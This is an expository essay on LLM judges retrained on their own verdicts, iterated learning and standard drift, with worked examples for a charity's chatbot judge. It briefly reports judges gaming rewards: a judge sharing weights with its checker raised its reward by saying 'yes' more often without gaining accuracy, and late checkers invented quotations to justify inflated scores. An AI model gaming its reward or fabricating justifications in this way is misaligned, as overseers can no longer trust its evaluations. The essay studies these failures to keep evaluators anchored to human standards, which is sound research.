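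Rubrics with different standards can produce similar rates. Sonnet's two chains ended up passing 64% and 67% of correct reports and catching 33% and 25% of the unanticipated omissions. One chain's rubric had 11 questions requiring advice. The other's had none but still included questions about completeness in 11 of the 12 systems.

On SummEdits, both of Opus's chains ended by passing 30 of the 51 consistent summaries, but they had started only three summaries apart. On RAGTruth, the gap between the chains shrank from 16 answers to seven. Since Opus had made each label-taught rubric by editing its own draft, the chains might have converged simply because later revisions undid those edits.

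Each reviser read the whole previous rubric, so these chains were not iterated learning, and the theorem about Bayesian learners does not predict where they end. All the judges and revisers were Claude models. Asgari and colleagues cite a study that found model-written rubrics to be coherent within a family of models but hard to transfer between families, so another family might drift toward different requirements.

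A proper convergence test would start many chains from rubrics that differ in known ways, such as requiring advice, forbidding it or not mentioning it, and run them until both the questions and the verdicts stopped changing. If the chains shared an attractor, rubrics from different starts would eventually differ no more than rubrics from the same start. The test would need to compare verdicts report by report, because averages revealed little about Sonnet's chains.

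Researchers could test iterated learning itself by showing each new model only a sample of its predecessor's pass and fail marks and having it write a rubric from them. They could estimate the prior separately by having fresh copies of the model write many rubrics without seeing any marks. If the models behave as samplers, the chains should end with the same mix of standards as those rubrics. Giving each generation 50 marks instead of 10 should make the chains converge more slowly but leave that mix unchanged. If chains that began with different rubrics stayed different however long they ran, the wording of the first rubric would matter much more than the theorem suggests.

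## Judges trained on their own verdicts

Several research groups have repeatedly retrained judges on the judges' own output and ended up with better judges. This is the strongest evidence against the argument for drift. Their methods differ from the charity's chain mainly in how they choose the verdicts used to train the next judge.

### Pairs whose order is known in advance

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained a judge without human preference labels. They began with about 20,000 requests that people had written to chatbots. For each one, a model wrote an ordinary answer, then a slightly different request and a good answer to that. If a tenant asks how to challenge a rent increase, for example, the altered request might be about negotiating the rent on a new flat. A good answer to the altered request is a fluent but poor answer to the original, so the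 researchers knew which answer was better.

A judge then compared the two answers up to 15 times and explained its reasoning each time. The researchers kept one explanation that ended in the expected verdict, and dropped the pair if none did. They trained Llama 3 70B on these explanations, had the new judge compare the pairs again, and repeated this for five rounds. Each round of training started from the original Llama model.

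Llama's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs with known preferences, rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round of training on synthetic pairs and to 88.3% after five. Training the same model on human ratings instead gave 85.6% after one round and 87.0% after four. About two thirds of the gain from synthetic pairs came in the first round, when a different model, Mixtral, supplied the verdicts. The next four rounds, in which Llama learned from its own verdicts, added 4.4 points.

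In this method, the researchers discard wrong verdicts before training the next judge. The previous judge supplies only the reasoning, and the known order of each pair determines which verdicts are correct in every generation. In the charity's chain, by contrast, Judge 2 learns whatever Judge 1 decided.

The pairs are a narrow anchor, though. They train a judge to prefer an answer to the question asked, but not to decide whether a blunt answer is better than a soothing one. The researchers also drop any pair that the judge gets wrong every time, and those may be the pairs where its bias is strongest.

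Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, used a similar method for judges that take images as well as text. For captions, their model inserted errors, such as changing a busy city centre to a quiet suburb. For questions with short answers, the model answered each question 16 times, and the researchers treated its most common answer as the better one. Over four rounds, accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 38% to 54%, with a dip in the third round.

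The gains were uneven. On another benchmark, accuracy on safety rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the lack of harmful content in their training pairs. On one set of captions, the judge picked the correct caption 52% of the time, down from 58%. A judge trained this way improves at the distinctions in its training pairs but may not improve at others.

Training pairs built from majority votes teach the judge to prefer the model's most common answer, which can be wrong. Surprisingly, they produced better judges than pairs built from the correct answers did, by 8.6% and 9.5% on the two relevant parts of the benchmarks. Majority voting left more examples to train on, which explains some but not all of the advantage. Moving a judge toward its model's most common answers can evidently help when those answers are usually right.

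In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained three models together for ten rounds. A Challenger writes difficult tasks, a Solver answers them, and a Judge scores the answers. The Judge learns from two kinds of answer pairs, both ranked by how the answers were produced rather than by its own scores. In the first, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver is trained to answer. In the second, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks counts as better than one the Solver wrote in one go.

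The assumed order was often wrong at first. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the answers and preferred the one assembled from subtasks in only 21.1% of first-round pairs, and in fewer than half until the fourth round. It agreed with the order of the Solver–Challenger pairs 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later. The Judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds of pair, so only about 55% of its first-round training labels matched Claude's choices.

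Yet the Judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the ten rounds. Most of the gain came on pairs where the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one, where accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. Accuracy fell slightly, from 97.4% to 96.7%, on pairs where the better answer is the more elaborate one. This is the opposite of the drift toward polished answers that the charity would fear, although the Judge was already very accurate at the start.

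Chu and colleagues also ran the loop with a Judge that never changed. The Solver improved about as quickly as it did with the changing Judge for three rounds, then levelled off. It ended 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones, so keeping an evaluator fixed can limit how much a model improves.

### Verdicts that come from the model itself

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on pairs of answers whose correct order was not known in advance. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, and kept a judging example only if its scores ranked the answers as people had. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them itself. The next version was trained to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest.

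After two rounds, GPT-4 rated the newest version better than the previous one in 47.7% of comparisons, worse in 12.5%, and tied in the rest. The model's rankings of answers also moved closer to human rankings, though Yuan and colleagues expect this effect to level off. The later training data contained only pairs of answers, not written verdicts, so the model's judging improved as a side effect of learning to answer. Two rounds are too few to reveal slow drift.

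*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a method that trains a model's judging directly. The same model answers, judges its answers, and compares pairs of its own judgments to decide which is more accurate. The preferred judgments become training data. When applied to Llama 3 8B, the method improved the correlation between the model's judgments and human ones. It also raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds, compared with 35.5% for a version without the judgment training. But the researchers trained the judging only in the first two rounds.

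The researchers also had to correct the judge's bias toward long answers, which earlier work had found made answers grow longer with each round. They chose the shortest answer among those with similarly high scores. The model also favoured long judgments when it compared its own, so they filtered those out. Newer judges may not share this bias, since Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length. But the loop avoided drifting toward longer answers partly because the researchers knew to look for this bias, and they would not have corrected one they didn't know about.

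*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified loop in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. The effect is easy to calculate for a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a number β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous model:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β) = old probability^(1 + 1/β)

If β is 1, each round squares the odds. A model that gives one answer a probability of 60% and the only other answer 40% will give the first answer 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, whether or not it is right. A mild preference becomes near certainty, much as it can in a chain of maximisers. This sharpening is useful when the answer the model prefers is usually correct, and the paper cites experiments in which such rewards outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

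### A judge scored by a copy of itself

In *RECURSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a training loop with no human labels in the reward. Their judge receives an answer and a rubric, writes out its reasoning, and gives a yes or no for each criterion. It makes eight attempts per answer. A copy of the judge, called the checker, reads each attempt and scores it from 0 to 4. Training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, and after every step the checker receives the judge's new weights.

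What matters is how the checker ranks the eight attempts:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If the scores are 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, the best attempts get an advantage of about 1.4, the middle ones 0 and the worst about −1.4. Taking a point off every score would leave these advantages unchanged, so a harsh or generous checker does no harm as long as it ranks the attempts correctly.

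In one version, the checker also answered yes or no for each criterion. The judge's share of "yes" verdicts rose from 73% to 79% and its reward rose by half, but its accuracy stayed flat. Because the judge and checker have the same weights, training the judge to write "yes" more often made the checker do so too, which raised the reward. In a version that used a single score from 0 to 4, the judge's accuracy rose by about six points over the same period.

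Liu and colleagues ran the main experiment on Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps, and chose step 130 as the best place to stop.

| Test | Who supplied the labels | Start | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria | Models, with human checks | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Full rubrics | A panel of models | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Medical answers | Physicians | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Summaries (correlation) | Human experts | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

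The judge improved on every test up to step 130. After that, it kept improving on the hard criteria, which resembled its training data, but got worse on the others. For the summaries, the judge answered 15 yes/no questions about each of 1,600 texts, and the researchers compared its answers with experts' ratings. By the end, its answers matched the experts' ratings less well than before training.

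### Knowing when to stop

To find the stopping point, Liu and colleagues used 100 prompts with about 250 hard criteria, whose labels people had verified. At regular intervals they calculated

V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3

Here A is the judge's accuracy and e is the checker's average error as a fraction of the four-point scale. The correct score for an attempt is 4 times the share of criteria it got right, so an attempt that got half right should score 2. The checker's error counts double because the reward depends on the difference between two scores, and both can be wrong.

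The checker's average error fell from 1.64 points to 1.03 by step 130, then rose to 1.32. Combining this error with the judge's accuracy gives a V of about 0.60 at the start, 0.74 at step 130 and 0.70 at the end. A developer who watched only accuracy on the hard criteria would have stopped at step 180, when the judge beat the original model on only two of four outside benchmarks.

The monitor uses only 100 prompts, so its estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for V at its peak is 0.685 to 0.797, which includes the final value, although comparing the same prompts at the peak and final steps would be more precise than this interval suggests. The full-rubric test, which was not used to choose the step, also peaked at step 130.

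The decline was milder in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Its full-rubric accuracy fell from 96.0% at the chosen step to 95.3% at the end, and its correlation with the summary ratings stayed at 0.548. But the researchers trained it for only 75 steps and penalised it for moving away from its starting point, while the 9B model trained for longer without that penalty. Gemma-4-E4B, smaller than either Qwen model, trained for 200 steps without a penalty and its correlation barely fell, from 0.466 to 0.463, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

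### What still ties these judges to people

None of these judges learned its standard only from its predecessor, as the first premise of the drift argument requires.

| Method | What the loop starts with | What limits or corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluators | Human-written requests and an instruction-tuned model | Pairs with a known order |
| Vision-language judges | Existing images and questions, and an instruction-tuned model | Inserted errors and majority votes; benchmark scores decide when to stop |
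| J-Zero | A reward model already trained on preferences | Pairs ordered by how the models produced them; benchmark scores decide when to stop |
| Self-Rewarding | Human-written answers and human rankings | Comparisons by Claude 2 decide when each round stops |
| Meta-Rewarding | An instruction-tuned model and human rankings | Corrections for length and position |
| RECURSE | An instruction-tuned model and fixed rubrics | Human-verified labels decide when to stop |

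The starting model may be the most important of these ties. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a model already reasonably aligned with human preferences, so moving toward that model's prior does less harm than the word "drift" suggests.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and treats every self-improvement loop as a claim that some signal can replace human judgment. It ranks these signals from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided assessment of itself, and finds that the strongest signals produce the strongest improvements. A pair with a deliberately inserted error is a fairly strong signal, but the charity's 5,000 marks from Judge 1 are a weak one because nothing in the process can show that a mark is wrong.

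### What a higher benchmark score means

Wang and colleagues' judge gained 12.9 points on RewardBench, but its agreement with human judgments on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. It had less room to improve there, since human annotators agree with one another only about 80% of the time. On a test based on human ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset, its accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. Overall, the judge moved a little closer to people and showed no sign of moving away over five rounds, but it came much less close than its RewardBench gain would suggest.

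The judge's gains on RewardBench varied by category. Its accuracy rose most on difficult chat questions, from 58.9% to 84.2%, but fell by a point on easy ones. Training pairs from other sources, such as mathematics or safety, mostly improved the categories that each source resembled.

A large average gain can also hide the loss of a rare distinction. Suppose the better answer is a blunt one in 2% of the charity's pairs. A judge that went from getting all of these right to getting all of them wrong would lose two points, and a 12.9-point gain elsewhere would far exceed that loss.

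In the RECURSE experiment, the labels came from a panel of other models, so the fall in full-rubric accuracy shows the judge moving away from that panel. The medical and summary tests are better evidence that it moved away from people. GPT-4 is also a model, so its preference for the later self-rewarding models doesn't show that people would prefer them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that models and their evaluators may adapt to each other while performance on independent criteria stagnates or declines.

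### Optimisation or transmission?

The late decline in RECURSE looks like drift, since each checker inherits its weights from the judge that the previous checker trained. But training at every step also favours whatever the checker overrates, which would happen even if the checker never changed.

Liu and colleagues tested this by training the same 9B judge with checkers that stayed fixed. The table gives results at the judge's best checkpoint and at the end of training.

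| Checker | Medical answers | Correlation with summary ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the judge, updated every step | 85.9% to 82.9% | 0.441 to 0.345 |
| Original model, never updated | 85.0% to 76.0% | 0.442 to 0.454 |
| Larger 27B model, never updated | 79.8% to 79.7% | 0.471 to 0.459 |

Accuracy on medical answers fell by nine points even when the original model was kept as a fixed checker, so that no standard passed from one checker to the next. Optimisation against a flawed score can therefore cause a large decline by itself. It doesn't seem to explain the result for summaries, where the correlation fell sharply only when the checker kept changing. That drop may come from transmission, but each version was run only once, so the evidence is weak.

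In another comparison, they tested transmission without optimisation by training the original 9B model to imitate 6,400 written verdicts from four other models, with no reward for high scores. Its correlation with the summary ratings fell from 0.422 to 0.329 after one handover. With about 17,000 verdicts, the correlation fell only to 0.394, which fits the idea that a wider bottleneck preserves more. But the teachers were different models from the student, and the researchers did not repeat the handover, so the result doesn't show whether the loss would grow along a chain.

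A proper control would run transmission and optimisation separately from the same starting model. To isolate transmission, researchers would train each new judge from a fresh copy of that model to reproduce a random sample of its predecessor's verdicts, regardless of how well they score. To isolate optimisation, they would train one judge against a fixed checker for the same number of updates. They would run each process and the full loop several times, then test all the resulting judges against the same human labels. This would show how much each process contributes and whether they make each other worse.

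An easier check, also suggested for the charity, would be to have old and new judges mark the same answers. Liu and colleagues found that late checkers gave scores of 3 or 4 to mediocre reasoning and sometimes invented quotations to justify those scores. If the original checker also scored that reasoning highly, this would suggest optimisation rather than a changed standard.

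## What keeps a chain on its original standard

Griffiths and Kalish's chain converges to the learners' prior when every generation receives the same amount of data and all of it comes from the previous learner. A developer can change either condition, by passing on more data with each generation or by adding evidence from outside the chain. The developer can also change the form in which a judge passes on its standard and which judge the next one learns from.

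### More verdicts at every step

Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, proved that a chain of samplers can keep its original rule indefinitely if each learner sees slightly more data than the last. When the rules are discrete, like the strict and lenient standards, the amount of data only has to grow with the logarithm of the generation number.

A chain can stay on its original standard if the number of verdicts each learner sees grows with the logarithm of t, the generation number. A learner's chance of adopting the wrong rule falls exponentially as it sees more verdicts, so the chance of an error in generation t can shrink as fast as 1/t². These chances add up to a finite total over infinitely many generations, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. If the number of verdicts is fixed, each generation adds the same small risk and the total grows without limit.

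Their theorem gives a sufficient number of verdicts for generation t:

(4 / d²) × ln(nt / εp)

Here n is the number of rules, p is the prior of the original rule, and ε is the acceptable probability of losing it. The distance d, from 0 to 1, measures how much the original rule's verdicts differ from its nearest rival's. For standards that fail 80% and 20% of borderline answers, d² is 0.36. To keep the probability of the strict standard, S, at 95% or more forever, the first judge needs 55 borderline verdicts, the tenth needs 80, and the hundredth needs 106.

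These numbers are higher than necessary because the proof uses loose bounds. With a fixed 55 verdicts per generation, the chain would take more than half a million generations to drift halfway to its prior. For a developer who replaces a judge only a few times, having enough informative verdicts therefore matters much more than increasing their number each generation.

The number of verdicts needed depends on how similar the standards are. If strict judges failed 55% of borderline answers and lenient judges failed 45%, the formula would give about 2,000 verdicts for the first judge and 2,900 for the tenth.

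On a continuous scale, rival standards can be arbitrarily close to the original, so d shrinks to zero and the formula breaks down. Chazelle and Wang treated this case separately, using normal distributions like those in the essay example. A judge that sees m marks of an essay moves about 0.25/m of the remaining distance toward the prior mean. The total movement stays small only if the sum of 1/m over all generations is finite. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, m has to grow faster than the generation number t. One schedule that satisfies the theorem keeps an essay that first earned a 4 within half a point of 4 on average, but it requires 5 marks in the first generation, 143 in the tenth and 4,500 in the hundredth.

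*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) found a similar threshold for chains with no shared bias. If each generation estimates an average from the same number of values generated by its predecessor, the expected squared error is ten times as large after ten generations as after one. If the sample doubles each generation, the error never exceeds twice its first value. With doubling, the charity would start with 5,000 pairs and need 2.56 million for its tenth judge. If the sample instead grew with the square of the generation number, the tenth judge would need about 405,000 pairs, and the error would stay below 2.7 times its first value. The sample must grow even faster if the estimates are biased.

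The previous judge supplies the extra verdicts, so they require computing time but no human labour. However, they preserve that judge's biases along with whatever remains of the original standard. Larger samples also don't preserve the balance of opinion when the advisers disagree. Chazelle and Wang note that a chain starting from a mixture of rules can stay among those rules without keeping their original proportions.

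Chazelle and Wang also let each learner pick its teacher at random from all earlier generations. In the continuous case, the data needed then grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of t. A randomly chosen teacher is usually much closer to the original teacher than the most recent one is. In a chain of judges built this way, the tenth judge is on average about three learning steps from the original teacher, and the hundredth about five.

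The charity could go further and have Judge 1 mark each year's new pairs, so that every later judge would be only two steps from the advisers. The charity would have to keep Judge 1 running, and Judge 1 would have to handle questions it had never seen. Every later judge would also inherit Judge 1's mistakes directly.

### Fresh verdicts from people

More data from inside the chain changes its speed, whereas human verdicts change where it ends. Suppose each judge in the two-standard example sees two verdicts from its predecessor and one from the advisers, who hold S, and treats all three alike. Its posterior on S is 0.965 after three fails, 0.632 after two, 0.097 after one and 0.007 after none. A strict judge then has a strict successor with probability 0.746, and a lenient judge has one with probability 0.254. The formula for two rules gives the endpoint:

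0.254 / (0.254 + 0.254) = 0.50

| Human verdicts per generation | Long-run probability of S with two inherited verdicts | Probability of S from the human verdicts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The last two columns are nearly the same, so in the long run the inherited verdicts add almost nothing to what each judge could learn from people directly. They also don't outweigh the human evidence. With 20 inherited verdicts and one human verdict, S still ends at 0.48, though the chain takes far longer to reach that value.

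Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, derived a similar result for languages. Their learners hear words and also see the things that people talk about. If learners expect a language to fit the world, the long-run probability of a language h is approximately

Σ P(h | x) Q(x)

where x is a set of things a learner might see and Q(x) is its probability. This is the average posterior that learners would reach from the world alone, provided that each learner sees a representative sample. If they see nothing, it reduces to the prior.

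Perfors and Navarro ran chains with squares that varied in size and brightness, using two chains of 20 people in each of three conditions. The first person in each chain learned a random word for every square. When the sizes fell into two clusters, the final words mostly distinguished small squares from large ones. When the brightnesses fell into two clusters, the words mostly distinguished dark squares from light ones. When sizes and brightnesses were both evenly spaced, the words followed neither division. Perfors and Navarro call the results preliminary because there were so few chains.

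The experiment also shows how outside evidence can hold a chain to the wrong standard. Judges see the answers as well as the marks, so if a chatbot's answers fall into a short group and a long group, judges might settle on a standard that separates short from long, whatever the advisers want. Outside evidence has to be about the advisers' standard to hold a chain to it.

That makes this remedy time-consuming. If one pair in 50 is informative, the advisers have to read about 250 pairs to give five useful verdicts. They could save time by reading only the pairs on which two judges disagree, but they would then miss mistakes the judges share.

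### Keeping the original marks

The charity could keep its 5,000 human marks in the training set instead of replacing them each year. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that models degrade when each generation's output replaces the real data, but don't collapse when the output is added to the real data.

In the essay example, accumulation stops the drift after the first judge but doesn't undo that judge's shift from 4 to 4.6. With replacement, the average mark for an essay that deserved a 4 rose to 4.6 with the first judge and 6.7 with the tenth. With accumulation, each judge learns from one mark by the original teacher and one by every earlier judge, and every judge gives 4.6 on average. Each later judge has more marks and so relies less on its prior, which exactly offsets the bias in the marks it inherits.

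The inherited marks still do some harm. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation adds so much synthetic data that the final model performs worse than one trained only on real data. In Xu and colleagues' example of estimating an average, accumulating equal batches makes the error 64% higher than using the original data alone. If the charity adds 5,000 machine-marked pairs a year, the human share falls to half for Judge 2 and a tenth for Judge 10. Giving the human marks more weight would help.

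Storing the advisers' original marks costs little, but those marks cover only old questions. If a new housing law raises questions that the advisers never marked, the judges have only one another's verdicts to go by. And if the advisers change their minds, the original marks will keep the judges on a standard that nobody wants any more.

### Writing from the full record

A chain that passes on summaries can lose evidence before anyone has understood its importance. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured this with 56 small text-based games whose rules players had to discover. One game shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the player has to work out that two of the lamps show the correct dial settings. Attempts scored from 0 to 5, depending on how far they got. The rules of each game fit into 300 characters, and every model averaged at least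 4.6 when given them.

In one arrangement, a single agent made eight attempts at a game and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents made one attempt each, and each passed a 300-character note to the next. All six models did worse in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its history. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain scored about as well as the single agent had after four attempts.

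Liu then changed what the agents could read. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, the chain of notes averaged 1.65 points over its last four attempts. When each writer could read the record of every earlier attempt, but was still limited to 300 characters, the average rose to 3.47. When the next agent received the record itself instead of a note, the average was 4.29, about the same as the single agent's 4.24. Most of the loss therefore came from writing each note from the previous one.

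Writing from the full record recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol on those games, 82% for GPT-6 Astra on the games where it lost most, and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Picking the games with the largest measured losses probably inflates these figures a little, because some of those losses would have been bad luck. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 61%.

The main problem with the notes was omissions, and mistakes were rare. In GPT-6.1 Sol's chains, a fact stated correctly in one note carried over to the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. Asking the writers to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference. A limit of 1,500 characters raised the score on the hardest games to 3.83, perhaps because the writers could include observations they didn't yet understand.

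Asgari and colleagues' revisers lost the open question in a similar way, so passing on the labelled reports with the rubric might have preserved it. But Liu's agents were discovering rules, and each made a fresh attempt at the game, so the percentages don't predict how much of a known standard a chain of rubrics would lose.

Keeping the record means storing it and giving every new writer time to read it. The charity might also have to delete tenants' personal details. If the record contained only marks, a new judge would still have to guess the advisers' reasons. A weak model might also summarise even a complete record badly.

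### Passing on beliefs as well as verdicts

In *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, Beppu and Griffiths (2009) varied whether learners saw evidence from the world and what they received from their predecessors. Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014) explain in *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* that learners who saw such evidence but received only examples from their predecessors ended up no more accurate than people who learned from the world alone. The table of human verdicts shows nearly the same result. Learners who received their predecessor's full beliefs eventually found the right answer, however little evidence each saw.

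A learner that passes on its full beliefs passes on its whole posterior, which the next learner uses as its prior. This is equivalent to passing on all the evidence anyone in the chain has seen. If the advisers supplied one verdict per generation, the average probability of S would be 0.52 after one generation, 0.66 after two, 0.86 after five and 0.96 after ten. If learners passed on only verdicts, it would stay near 0.50.

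Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, accepts that communicating beliefs speeds up the accumulation of knowledge, but rejects the stronger claim that knowledge cannot accumulate without it. If that claim were true, she argues, nobody could explain how people acquired the ability to communicate beliefs.

Whalen and colleagues tested a kind of message between examples and full beliefs. People had to work out which of eight blocks were "blickets" after seeing two, four or six of the blocks placed on a machine that usually lit up for a blicket. They also saw how the previous person had classified all eight. Accuracy improved over the first few generations, but in most conditions the improvement was limited, as their model had predicted. A rubric resembles these classifications because it gives one complete standard without showing how sure its writer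 was of each part.

A judge could pass on probabilities by labelling each pair "60% likely to be better" instead of "better". This takes little extra work, but the probabilities have to be accurate, and models' stated probabilities often contradict one another. The next judge must also avoid counting its prior again. Suppose a judge is 87% sure of S and passes that belief on. If each successor applies the original odds of 3 to 7 again, confidence in S falls to 75%, then 56%, then 35%.

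### Choosing which judge to learn from

Learners can preserve a good method that is hard to teach if they can see who uses it successfully. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022), 3,450 people had to find the hidden order of six images by comparing two at a time, and they earned more if they used fewer comparisons. The experiment had 20 populations of 12 generations. In half of them, people could see how well members of the previous generation had performed before choosing whom to learn from. In the other half, the scores were hidden.

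Many people found a method called selection sort, which uses the same 15 comparisons every time and is easy to teach. A better method, gnome sort, uses earlier results to choose each comparison and sometimes needs only five. Gnome sort came to dominate eight of the ten populations with visible scores, while selection sort dominated nine of the ten without them. Even so, 65% of those who learned from a high performer did not become one. Visible scores preserved the better method by exposing more people to it, which made up for the many who failed to learn it.

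In a follow-up experiment, people passed on complex methods mainly through demonstrations, and written descriptions helped less. This is a reason to pass on graded examples along with a rubric, especially if the standard depends on circumstances, for example if a blunt answer is sometimes kinder than a soothing one.

For judges, selection might mean training several candidates and keeping the best. In the two-standard example, suppose each generation has two candidates that learn from separate pairs of verdicts. If the developer can recognise a strict judge and keeps one whenever possible, the long-run probability of S rises from 0.30 to 0.70. With five candidates it reaches 0.99. But if the developer shares the lenient bias and keeps a lenient judge whenever possible, the probability of S falls to 0.04 with just two candidates.

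Thompson and colleagues' participants had a reliable score because anyone could count the comparisons. A developer has no such count for a judge of essays. They might be tempted to score it by its agreement with the previous judge, but that favours whatever the chain already does. The successful filters described earlier used a reference outside the chain, such as the fixed scorer in the self-training experiment, the human labels in Asgari and colleagues' gate, and the human-verified prompts that set RECURSE's stopping point. The developer therefore has to pay both to train extra candidates and to get human verdicts for testing them.

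### When repeated human selection backfires

People can also steer a chain by choosing which of a model's outputs the next model learns from. Earlier work found that this kind of curation steadily improves a model that trains only on its own outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that this result can reverse when two models train on each other's outputs. Curating one model's outputs changes the other model, whose outputs then help train the first, and this indirect effect can outweigh the direct one.

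For example, the charity's chatbot might share training text with a model that writes formal letters. When the advisers select the chatbot's plainest answers, the letter-writing model also learns from those answers, and its output then becomes training text for the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two models settle at a single stable point if enough of each round's training data is real, but that point may not match what the advisers want. The proof assumes a simpler training objective than neural networks have, though they also report experiments in which more curation did not always improve alignment.

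Curation can also turn a mild preference into a uniform rule. Suppose half of a model's answers are blunt and half soothing, and the advisers choose the blunt one in 60% of mixed pairs. If each new model reproduces the mix of chosen answers, the share of blunt answers rises to 55% after one round of random pairings, 74% after five and 89% after ten, then approaches 100%. The advisers may have chosen soothing answers 40% of the time because those answers suited some tenants, but repeated selection eventually removes almost all of them.

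*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses this process with two selectors, a model's owner and the public. The owner first picks outputs for training, and the public then picks among the new model's outputs. If their favourite outputs partly overlap, only the overlap survives in the long run. If there is no overlap, only the owner's favourites remain for the public to choose from.

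They also prove that when the two sides' favourites differ, no process of this kind can at once keep what each side alone likes best, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from any starting point. The proofs assume fixed preferences and an endless process in which the original data become a negligible share of the total. The results therefore don't cover a chain that keeps the original human data at a constant share.

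If Judge 1 discards blunt answers before the charity's advisers see them, the advisers can only pick the least soothing of the rest. They could avoid this by marking a random sample of unfiltered answers, though they would have to read many poor ones.
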